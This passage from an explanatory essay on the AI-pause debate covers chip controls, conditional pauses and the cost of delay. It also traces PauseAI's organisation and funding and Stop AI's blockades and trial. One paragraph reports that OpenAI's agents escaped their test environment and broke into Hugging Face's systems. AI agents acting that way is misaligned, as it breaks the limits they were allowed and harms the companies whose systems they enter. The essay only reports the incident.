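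It is doubtful that governments could keep chips from such a country. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge. It also notes that within a year of the United States tightening controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to prevent. PauseAI acknowledges SMIC's progress but says the company is about three years behind and that a large share of its chips are faulty. On that evidence, chip controls can delay a determined state but probably can't stop it indefinitely.

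Some defenders of a pause called it a stop-gap that would give governments time to agree on stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap does not guarantee a global agreement, and that its defenders had to consider what would happen without one. This is a good argument against a long pause in one country, but it has little force against Stop the AI Race's demand, because that pause would begin only when everyone joined it.

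American companies and policymakers are reluctant to slow down alone because they fear losing the lead to China and because so much money is at stake. A record one-third of US wealth depends on shares tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026 more than 1,100 industry insiders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a letter about coordinating the pace of AI development. They wanted a way to slow development but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's reply: "It is their company. They could just stop." Experts told Fortune (2026) that less cautious rivals would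 then gain ground.

Belrose also worried that enforcing a global pause would require institutions powerful enough to bring about a permanent worldwide tyranny. Defenders of a pause answered that states already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that watching a few large data centres is no harder. That answer is reasonable as long as dangerous training needs thousands of expensive chips. But PauseAI itself expects that someone may eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. To prepare for that, it suggests banning the publication of some algorithms and enforcing the ban with the methods states use against illegal pornography. Such enforcement would reach into homes and universities, which makes Belrose's worry much harder to dismiss.

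### Should a pause wait for a failed test?

Some safety researchers preferred a conditional pause, which begins only when a trigger is met. For example, a developer might have to pause when a model can complete 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version of a pause for the whole industry. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and other developers pause related work when they hear of the failure. They all resume only once they have adequate safeguards.

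Waiting to pause has advantages. Researchers get to study stronger models, and far more people will agree to stop building something demonstrably dangerous than to stop at GPT-4. Belrose feared that an immediate pause would bring a "winter" in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), with false speculation becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test it. Sloan's report partly answers this. Crediting Anthropic's Jack Clark, he writes that existing models would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades even if development stopped at once. But researchers could not learn everything about a stronger system by studying those models.

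Elmore answered that nobody knows where the last safe stopping point is, that one violation could be fatal if the next step after it is superintelligence, and that campaigners can't predict how long it will take to win a pause. Someone who had written about a pause with Meindertsma compared the conditional approach to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to stop at the edge. A critic replied that each round of tests thins the mist.

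OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So a company can stop some work when something goes wrong. But Fortune reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. By early September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in cybersecurity and other fields.

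This supports the campaigners on one point, since a trigger is of little use if the developer is slow to notice that it has been met. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 was the right place to stop. A conditional pause with outside testers and legal force would answer much of the objection, and it would need nearly the same institutions as PauseAI's treaty.

### Does a pause add anything to ordinary regulation?

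In a later forum discussion, one critic argued that nearly all regulation slows AI down because companies have to spend time complying. On this view, a chip register, mandatory safety tests or better protection against theft would cause some delay but also bring another benefit, whereas a pause would only cause delay.

A supporter replied that none of these measures matters unless work stops when a company crosses a red line, which requires someone with the power to halt it. The critic was also attacking a pause without other measures, which few of the groups propose. PauseAI's plan includes independent testing and chip tracking, and would keep the most dangerous systems on hold until their builders prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe.

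The objection applies better to Stop the AI Race, whose promise contains no safety rules. Its supporters could answer that a pause gives governments time to write some.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses a pause in this way. According to their summary, advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. Superintelligence would remain illegal, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Under such a law, companies that now resist regulation would have a reason to want the regulator set up quickly, whereas rules that take effect while development continues give them a reason to delay.

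### How much delay is a smaller risk worth?

Matthew Barnett, who was a researcher at Epoch AI when he joined the debate in 2023, raised probably the hardest objection. He expects advanced AI to do a great deal of good, so people would die because of a delay. If a cure for cancer arrives in 15 years when it could have come in five, it will be too late for many people it could have saved. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that cut it by about 10 points.

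Barnett gave no break-even point, but it is easy to work out. Take a world population of 8.2 billion and 62 million deaths a year, and count only extinction. Five years of delay then cost 310 million lives multiplied by the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. Cutting the chance of extinction saves, on average, the size of the cut multiplied by everyone alive:

break-even cut in risk = (years of delay × deaths per year × share prevented) ÷ lives lost in an extinction

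If AI would prevent every death, a five-year delay has to cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.38 points is enough.

Barnett's two figures fall on opposite sides of this line. Cutting the risk by 0.001 percentage points would save 82,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose unless AI would prevent less than about one death in 3,800. Cutting it by 10 points would save 820 million, more than the delay would lose even if AI would prevent every death.

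The result also depends on how dangerous AI is, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose AI would prevent all deaths. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the low end of the survey median that Grace cited, a five-year pause must remove three-quarters of it. At 10 percent, it must remove a little over a third. Each additional year of pause requires cutting the risk by about another 0.76 percentage points. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's call to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

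Counting deaths rather than years of life may exaggerate the harm of delay. If AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, the people it saved might gain ten more years each, while an average person alive today has perhaps 45 left to lose. Measured in years of life, the 3.8 points fall to about 0.8. But the calculation leaves out any benefits to people who would have survived anyway, such as more wealth or better health, and including those would raise the figure again.

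*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) modelled the question in more detail, also for people who already exist. Bostrom, whose book had made extinction risk from AI famous, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he feared that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he turned 65.

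*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets future generations aside, as Bostrom says in the online version. Counting them would change the answer greatly, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a five-year delay would hardly affect them. The table gives the cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify a five-year delay.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Counting only people now alive | Adding 100 billion future people | Adding 10 trillion future people |
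|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 0.29 | 0.0031 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.0015 |
| A tenth | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |

Even if AI would prevent every death, Barnett's 0.001 points become worthwhile at about 31 trillion lives. Reaching that number would take about 235,000 years at today's rate of roughly 132 million births a year.

Barnett didn't think such totals should decide the matter. He would give distant benefits less weight because people can predict less the further ahead they look. Others objected that a fixed yearly discount leads to absurd results. At 1 percent a year, one life today counts for more than 8.2 billion lives 2,300 years from now. Barnett agreed that a more flexible discount had a decent case, but he still thought it dubious to accept large, clear losses now for a tiny and speculative reduction in risk.

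Most supporters of a pause can make their case without the trillions, because they expect a pause to cut the risk by much more. Two people in the same discussion estimated that a five-year delay would cut it by about 10 percentage points or more, enough to pass even the strictest test in the table. Barnett found an effect that large implausible. Neither side could measure the effect, which depends heavily on what safety researchers could achieve in five years without access to stronger models.

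## How do the law-abiding groups work, and who pays for them?

New volunteers join PauseAI by signing up on its website or on Discord, a chat service. According to PauseAI, an automated message then alerts an onboarding team, and a team member invites the newcomer to a one-to-one call. On the call, the team member asks the newcomer to act with a local group, start a group where there isn't one, or join an international team with a particular job.

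### From the chat server to a politician's office

Anyone can join the chat server, so vetting comes later. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Elmore said the movement vets its volunteers to avoid any association with extreme views. The man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but Elmore said he had gone no further in the onboarding and had never held a role. This vetting covers people who act in the group's name, and organisers learn little from it about the majority, who only read and post. An undated PauseAI tally lists more than 2,000 members on the server and more than 100 volunteers.

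In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the organisation could absorb. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a would-be leader in a new city plan a first event, then travels there to hand out flyers and run the event. The new group joins a monthly call, and the national organisation tries to make sure the group would survive if its leader moved away. The organisation offers local groups topics and activities for their meetings, though many prefer to run their own experiments. One American organiser went to a music festival to talk to people in the queue.

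Few people who sign up take part regularly. In 2026, the British group's director estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and that perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked.

PauseAI wants its organisers to train new organisers and to recruit through people they already know. Its leaders cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in having friends in the campaign and some experience of organising. The comparison is limited, because handing out flyers in a European city isn't dangerous, but it helps explain why PauseAI lists friendship and social gatherings among its values.

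Protests are a small part of the groups' activity. In an early tally, PauseAI counted more than 15 protests and more than 100 other events, including flyering sessions and lobbying workshops. For many volunteers, the first political act is writing a letter. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, runs online letter-writing workshops timed to particular events. One series covered the hearings on SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. PauseAI's European chapters use a tool called Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Before the Indian government's AI summit in February 2026, twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries in a joint campaign.

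PauseAI's leaders say that representatives judge amateur letters by how many arrive and how much effort each writer made to find the right person and think of something to say, rather than by their prose. This is plausible, but Activoice removes most of that effort. An email that takes a minute to send is weaker evidence that the sender will remember the issue at an election.

Meetings with congressional offices take more effort. By November 2024 De Simone had spoken to 16 offices, and he planned to reach more than 50 others within six months, according to PauseAI US (2024). He reported that many of the people he met had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI until he raised it. He presents a pause as a policy for safe innovation and compares it to government regulation of aircraft and nuclear power. He also tries to persuade staff that superintelligence would be a doomsday device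 rather than a weapon for the first country to build it, because it would be as deadly to its builder as to anyone else.

One prospective donor asked why Congress needed another lobbyist on AI safety when the Center for AI Safety and others already had lobbyists there. Elmore answered that other groups' authority came from prestige or money, while hers came from grassroots support. De Simone added that most of the others worked on domestic rules, while he was arguing for a treaty. Elmore's answer depends on the group having enough supporters in a representative's district to get noticed, which few local groups could have claimed in 2024.

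British volunteers use similar methods to lobby Parliament. They have drafted amendments and speeches for sympathetic MPs, and in October 2025 they screened a documentary about SB 1047 in Parliament. Two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff came.

### Keeping to the law and to the message

Everyone at a PauseAI protest is supposed to follow a code of conduct that forbids physical and verbal aggression. Protesters must obey the law and cooperate with the police, unless an instruction conflicts with their rights or safety. They must also avoid saying or doing anything that could undermine the movement's message or reputation. Under a rule called "action over doom", PauseAI asks them to talk about solutions.

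The code rules out violence on moral grounds and because it would discredit the cause faster than anything else. PauseAI's leaders also rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that politicians take a movement seriously when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A fight with the police would make PauseAI look less worthy, and a crowd with twenty different demands would make it look less united, so the organisation cares about slogans nearly as much as about the law.

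PauseAI's chapters may run their own campaigns, but they have to adopt shared documents on mission, values and public positions, and they can't contradict them. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national team, and important national requests go to the international communications director. The international body owns the brand and can withdraw a chapter's licence to use it. PauseAI's leaders particularly fear that journalists will portray the group as anti-technology, or that newcomers with another agenda will take over a chapter.

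The British group sees its name as another safeguard, because campaigners often have short-term reasons to soften a demand, and it is difficult to soften one that is printed on every placard. But PauseAI US shares the name, and the international body doesn't seem to have formal control over that group. PauseAI US coaches its volunteers to be polite to congressional staff but also endorses moralising and confrontation in public, whereas the British chapter aims for a more measured tone than most campaigns. Someone offended by one group's posts may well blame the other.

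### The protests of 2023 and 2024

PauseAI lists fifteen protests from 19 May 2023 to 12 February 2024, six of them in London. Ten of the fifteen took place in the first two months. Volunteers then protested less often and timed their protests to events that journalists were already covering.

Elmore's protest outside Meta in September 2023, which the list marks as "not officially PauseAI", was against the company's release of its model weights. A journalist could explain the dispute in a sentence, and Meta could in principle have met the demand by changing a single policy.

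A protest at a summit works differently, because the protesters want the meeting to succeed. In Brussels in May 2023, PauseAI asked governments to hold a summit on AI. The British government opened one at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and PauseAI protested outside. The campaigners had to persuade the governments inside to discuss a pause, which is harder to communicate than opposition.

On 12 February 2024, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. This protest also targeted a single company, but PauseAI objects to OpenAI's whole purpose, so no small concession from the company would have satisfied them.

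In May 2024 PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul. The countries included Brazil, Germany, Australia, Norway, Britain and the United States. Coordinating protests makes small groups look like part of something larger. It also suits a demand for a treaty, since each government can see that campaigners are pressing others too. PauseAI held a larger round of protests before the Paris summit of February 2025, with new ones in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

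PauseAI US sees protests as both the core of its volunteer organising and a way to reach the public. It argues that people find it hard to believe AI is dangerous when nobody is protesting. Protests also turn strangers into colleagues, which may matter more when a crowd is small.

### PauseCon

By 2025 the groups had more willing volunteers than experienced ones. In response, PauseAI started a training conference called PauseCon, which it first held in London in June 2025. About 60 volunteers from several countries attended. Some had already met politicians, while others still felt awkward discussing AI risk with their families. The speakers included Connor Leahy of ControlAI and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Participants learned to organise and to talk to the press, handed out flyers, and joined a protest at Google DeepMind's office.

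PauseAI followed this with a conference in Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026, which drew about 80 people from fifteen countries. After two days of workshops, they went to the European Parliament, where eight MEPs attended a public conference with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The volunteers then demonstrated in the square outside, with police authorisation and a large black box representing AI systems that nobody understands.

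In Brussels, PauseAI called on the European Union to start negotiating a treaty that would pause AI development "beyond the current state of the art". This was softer than the group's own treaty proposal, which would stop training at roughly the level of GPT-4, a model nearly three years old by then. The organisers may have thought politicians would be more willing to halt AI development at its current level than to return to an earlier one.

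Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told the leaders that she agreed with their position but needed more public support, and they have often repeated the story since. They took it as confirmation that politicians lack voters who care about the issue, not arguments about it. She may have been right, but any politician can also say this to any campaign as a polite way to decline.

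PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026 and described it as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people, some from as far away as Alaska and Idaho. They first asked offices to support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and to make a public statement on extinction risk. As a more moderate request, they could ask an office to back the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal.

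A MIRI employee who took part found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone, because being polite to everyone is part of a congressional staffer's job. Pairing somebody who knew AI with somebody who knew policy seemed to work best. The closing protest at the Capitol drew little attention from passers-by, who see many protests. It was the employee's first protest, and they left more willing to go to another.

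Leahy advised the volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", since a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The MIRI employee noted that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign, and thought Leahy's advice was good for a think tank but less useful for a constituent.

### Future AI only, or a broader coalition?

People dislike AI for many reasons besides the risk of extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes opposition from scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren. A group that wants large crowds has an obvious reason to work with them.

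PauseAI US's 2024 appeal describes a coalition of people who want a pause for any reason, including artists worried about copyright, climate activists, and members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The group worked with union representatives whose main concern was control over actors' digital likenesses, and tried to add the danger of extinction to their case. When someone who doubted that danger asked what the movement could offer them, Elmore replied that people who fear present harms and people who fear extinction need not quarrel, because not building stronger models would help with both.

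This is true of some harms, such as the loss of jobs to systems that don't exist yet, but less true of others. During a pause in training new models, people could still make deepfakes with existing ones, and the pause would not compensate artists whose work companies had already used. Allies who care mostly about those problems have reason to ask for something else.

The British group presents itself as a campaign about human-level and superhuman AI. It expects AI companies' progress to alarm more and more people, and many of its recruits to be people who then look for a group with that focus. It also talks about job losses and autonomous weapons, both as serious problems and as a first step towards thinking about extinction.

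On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched in coalition with a new group called Pull the Plug and several smaller ones past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people took part. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier to campaign against AI's present harms. The march's official aim was to get Altman and Dario Amodei to publicly say they would support a pause backed by a treaty.

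One marcher, who feared extinction and had never protested before, published an unhappy account of the day. Speakers attacked monopolies and the use of nuclear power for data centres, but mentioned extinction only a few times. The marcher was glad to chant "Pause AI" but not to tell "techbros" to get back in the basement, and felt the event had become a general left-wing protest against technology companies. They said they might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one run with a group they disliked.

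This was the strongest kind of evidence for critics of coalitions, because it came from somebody who already wanted a pause. A similar problem had come up in 2024. Another campaigner recalled that the best speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI that year had talked about Palestine.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was meant for journalists, politicians and the general public, most of whom have hardly thought about superintelligence. The volunteer thought that more people had come, that the message had lost little, and that people who worry about companies taking power away from ordinary people could naturally come to worry about machines doing the same. After the march, members of the British group argued at length in their chat about whether to use the word "techbro", and those against it seem to have won.

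The two sides also remember the end of the day differently. The march finished with an assembly, where small groups discussed AI at a dozen or so tables. PauseAI's leaders say that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause by themselves. The unhappy marcher heard a final summary that put extinction first in a long list. One table reported that the only thing all its members could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The marcher admitted to mostly not listening after that, and PauseAI's leaders had an incentive to report a success to donors, so neither account is conclusive.

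Later in the year the two groups marched separately. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November for a moratorium. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join blocs for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union campaigners, and called for regulation and democratic oversight of AI. It didn't mention extinction or a pause. So the earlier joint march doesn't seem to have persuaded Pull the Plug to adopt PauseAI's cause, though PauseAI later drew a larger crowd without it.

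Campaigners have found other ways to reach people with more immediate worries. In 2026, PauseAI's chapters ran a joint campaign under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". In France, it brought in six partner organisations and collected more than seventy personal testimonies, but PauseAI kept control of the message. A nationwide protest in the United States in October 2026 could appeal both to people who want better rules and to people who want a complete stop. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that the protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully.

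### Who runs the groups

For its first two and a half years, PauseAI had a leadership team of around twenty people. A different mix of them attended each meeting, and the team made many decisions on the chat server. In December 2025 PauseAI began to replace this arrangement with a small paid executive team under Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years. Senior volunteers now advise the executives through a council. The organisation also adopted a rule that anything not written down doesn't count.

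The new PauseAI is a federation of more than fifteen national groups, which increasingly have to raise their own money. The French chapter is the first to support itself. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months.

PauseAI US remains outside the federation. PauseAI's fundraising appeal in mid-2026 mentioned the American group only to say that it was separate. One reader objected that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing its history with PauseAI US, and a PauseAI employee promised a fuller account later. Donors had a fair reason to ask, since much of the public can't tell the two groups apart.

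### Who pays

PauseAI's leaders put its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, or roughly $200,000 a year, for work in more than fifteen countries. Income for each year is harder to establish because the Dutch foundation behind the group dates from February 2024 and its first accounting period runs to the end of 2025, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. The foundation's board members are unpaid.

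| Group | Period | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI and its chapters | 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 | Total budget |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | $100,000 | Only grant in US tax filings |
| PauseAI US | 2025 | $292,000 to $299,000 a year | Planned spending |
| PauseAI UK | 2026 | About £100,000 a year | Staff and activities |
| PauseAI UK | Two months in 2026 | About £13,000 | Gifts from individuals |

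The largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired PauseAI's name, as Goldman reports. The institute received $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*, about 75 times what PauseAI had spent in its whole existence. PauseAI also obtained a grant of $10,000 a month in advertising from Google, although its volunteers protest against Google's AI laboratory. From its own funds, PauseAI has given more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects.

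PauseAI US came close to running out of money in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger funders of AI safety, had supported it with several "speculation grants", which the fund makes quickly between its main rounds. Elmore expected more from the main round but received nothing, which left the group with enough money to last until the end of the year. It needed $150,000 to keep going until the middle of 2025. PauseAI US budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, far more than for events or running costs.

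An individual donor then gave the group one bitcoin, worth about $90,000, through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and complained that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical research. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists only one grant to the group, $100,000 in 2024 from the charity behind Manifund. Most of that was probably the bitcoin, so a grant that looks like institutional support in the tax records may have come largely from one person.

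The fund doesn't seem to have explained its decision publicly. Some of the group's supporters pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Others replied that he generally doesn't vote on its grants. Elmore suspected that the people who do vote might favour the industry more than they realised. A single rejection can't show this, because funds turn down many applicants for ordinary reasons.

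She also received no money from effective altruism's public donation election, in which forum users vote on how to divide a pot of money. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalls answering many demanding questions and ranking well. A few donors gave separately after reading the discussion. She concluded that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time.

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky made the early case for caution about publicity. It gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Neither PauseAI US's 2024 appeal nor PauseAI's 2026 appeal mentions a grant from it. PauseAI's total budget since 2023 is less than 0.15 percent of what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025.

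Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to run a grassroots group and is hardly neutral, but the difference in scale is not in doubt. It is much less certain that more money would produce a proportionally larger movement. PauseAI's leaders think it would, and in 2026 they asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand everywhere at once. Their existing money would run out in October.

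PauseAI UK's finances were tighter still. The international body had always paid the group's costs but could do so only until the end of June 2026. In its appeal, PauseAI UK reported that it had enough money for about three months of minimal spending and had received about £13,000 in donations over the previous two months. Donations at that rate would have covered a little over three-quarters of its usual costs. It was still trying to raise the rest when it had to decide whether to accept money from donors who wanted to remain anonymous.

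PauseAI UK decided to accept anonymous gifts because a large share of the money on offer came with that condition. It says some donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation, while others support think tanks that don't want to be associated with grassroots campaigning. A secret donor could use the group against a competitor, or bet on AI shares and pay for protests that might move the price. So the group collects basic details from anyone who gives more than £1,000. Above £10,000, it also asks where the money came from and whether the donor has major financial interests in AI, and the board has to approve the gift. Outsiders still have to trust the board, which includes the group's director and PauseAI's founder. The director would have preferred to publish every donation, and found it a bit embarrassing that a campaign to make pausing respectable had donors who wouldn't support it openly.

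## Why did some activists turn to breaking the law, and what followed?

Two determined volunteers left PauseAI in 2024 because of its rule against breaking the law. Sam Kirchner, then in his mid-twenties, was a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle who had studied neuroscience. Guido Reichstadter, a father of two from Miami, was nearly twenty years older and had much more experience of protest. Morgan (2026), who later interviewed Reichstadter, reports that he spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change in April 2022. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He had first worried about very powerful AI as a student, and ChatGPT made the worry concrete.

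The two men met through PauseAI and agreed that the cause needed civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently in protest. They moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and founded Stop AI. Most of its early members lived together for a time in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED.

### Two accounts of the split

Both sides agree that they split over tactics, but they describe the split differently. PauseAI told Transformer that its leadership had not allowed Kirchner and Reichstadter to take illegal direct action. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Morgan, drawing on Reichstadter's account, says the two men started their own group to do what PauseAI forbade. Elmore spoke to Goldman days after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, when she had good reason to stress how early she had removed them.

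PauseAI US has said that it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. The two statements are consistent if the protest took place before Stop AI's founding.

When Elmore described animal advocacy in 2023, she included activists who break into farms at night. She could consistently think that a movement has room for such people and still not want them in her organisation, because a group that asks congressional staff for meetings has more to lose from an arrest. Stop AI made any informal alliance unlikely anyway, because its members heckled speakers at safety events, including an effective altruism conference, and the group criticised even Yudkowsky on social media.

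### The case for breaking the law

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, became Stop AI's best-known member apart from its founders. She had protested for decades, including against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, and met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestinian demonstration. In November 2025 she told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what they would do if they believed the same.

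Her question is a good one, but a blockade isn't the only possible answer. Somebody who expects a catastrophe within three years should choose whatever is most likely to prevent it, and would need a further argument to show that breaking the law works better than lobbying. Stop AI argued from history, claiming on its website that nonviolent movements can win quickly when enough people cooperate. It followed the example of British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. But its press conferences in 2026 drew about 20 people, so it lacked the numbers its argument required.

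Reichstadter also argued from self-defence. He said that OpenAI was not a legitimate business, because it threatened everyone, and that people have a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. This argument applies however few people join in, but it requires the action to protect somebody, and a few people at one entrance could delay OpenAI's work by a few hours at most.

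The most realistic defence of the blockades is that they attracted attention. Reichstadter said that people around the world had noticed them and that they had led to a demand for Altman to testify in court. Stop AI also expected the public to be more receptive than the technology industry. In a 2024 press release, one of its organisers argued that PauseAI might look radical to people in tech, but that neither PauseAI nor stopping AGI altogether would look radical to the general public.

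### The blockades

Stop AI lists three blockades in the autumn of 2024. Its members blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building in San Francisco on 12 September, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter, who were due in court on 6 January 2025 but expected a delay. The two defendants planned to argue that the blockades were justified because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

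With those charges still pending, they went back on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) states that Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them, and the company called the police. It says officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. Transformer reported three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

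Kirchner had announced through a bullhorn that the group's members would put their bodies on the line to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. But it was a Saturday and KQED reported that the offices were closed, so the protest can hardly have delayed that work. Later reports said the protesters had tried to keep employees from getting to work, which fits the earlier blockades better than this one.

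### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan. Stop AI later said he had been removed. On 1 September he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and stopped eating. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. Within days the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Transformer reported three hunger strikers outside AI companies that month.

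A hunger strike on a public pavement needn't break any law, puts only the striker at risk, and suits a very small movement because one person can do it. Several technology publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded. Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, in his words, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Journalists have often credited this strike to Stop AI, although he had left the group before it began. He shared a criminal case with its members and continued to appear at their events, and in 2026 a reporter still described him as affiliated with it. This makes it hard to separate Stop AI clearly from its former members, a problem that became more serious that November.

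### A subpoena on stage

In November 2025 Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when an investigator from the public defender's office walked on and served him with a subpoena to testify at the trial of Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Stop AI celebrated online and predicted that for the first time in history a jury of ordinary people would consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

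The defendants didn't dispute that they had blocked OpenAI. KQED reported that they had taken minor charges to trial to publicise their cause, and Altman's appearance would have helped them do that. Altman's lawyers tried to have his subpoena thrown out. On 21 November a judge left that decision to the trial judge, and Levy reports in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that the court postponed the trial to 5 December.

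On 4 December, before the trial began, police again arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI, for allegedly violating an order that barred him from the premises. He was in jail without bond the next day. The court postponed the trial again, to 29 January, and in December a judge threw out Altman's subpoena. When the case went to trial in 2026, Kaufmyn was tried alone, becoming the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

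### What the necessity defence requires

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, the claim that a defendant broke the law to prevent something worse. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, describes this defence as a decision not to punish someone who did commit the offence. The defendant must prove that each of six requirements is more likely than not to have been met. The table applies these requirements to the February 2025 blockade.

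| What the defendant must prove | Kaufmyn's position |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Difficult. She expected extinction within one to three years, which is soon for a forecast but slow for an emergency |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Very difficult. Police offered her the pavement, and other groups were lobbying lawfully |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Easy for a sit-in at a closed office |
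| She actually believed the act was necessary | Fairly easy, since she was willing to go to jail |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Very difficult. A chained door on a Saturday would not stop OpenAI |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Easy |

A juror could agree with Kaufmyn that AI may well cause human extinction and still convict her, because the requirements that are hardest to meet concern the blockade and its alternatives rather than the danger. Her side's best argument also counted against her on those requirements, since a protest meant to attract attention prevents harm only if other people then act.

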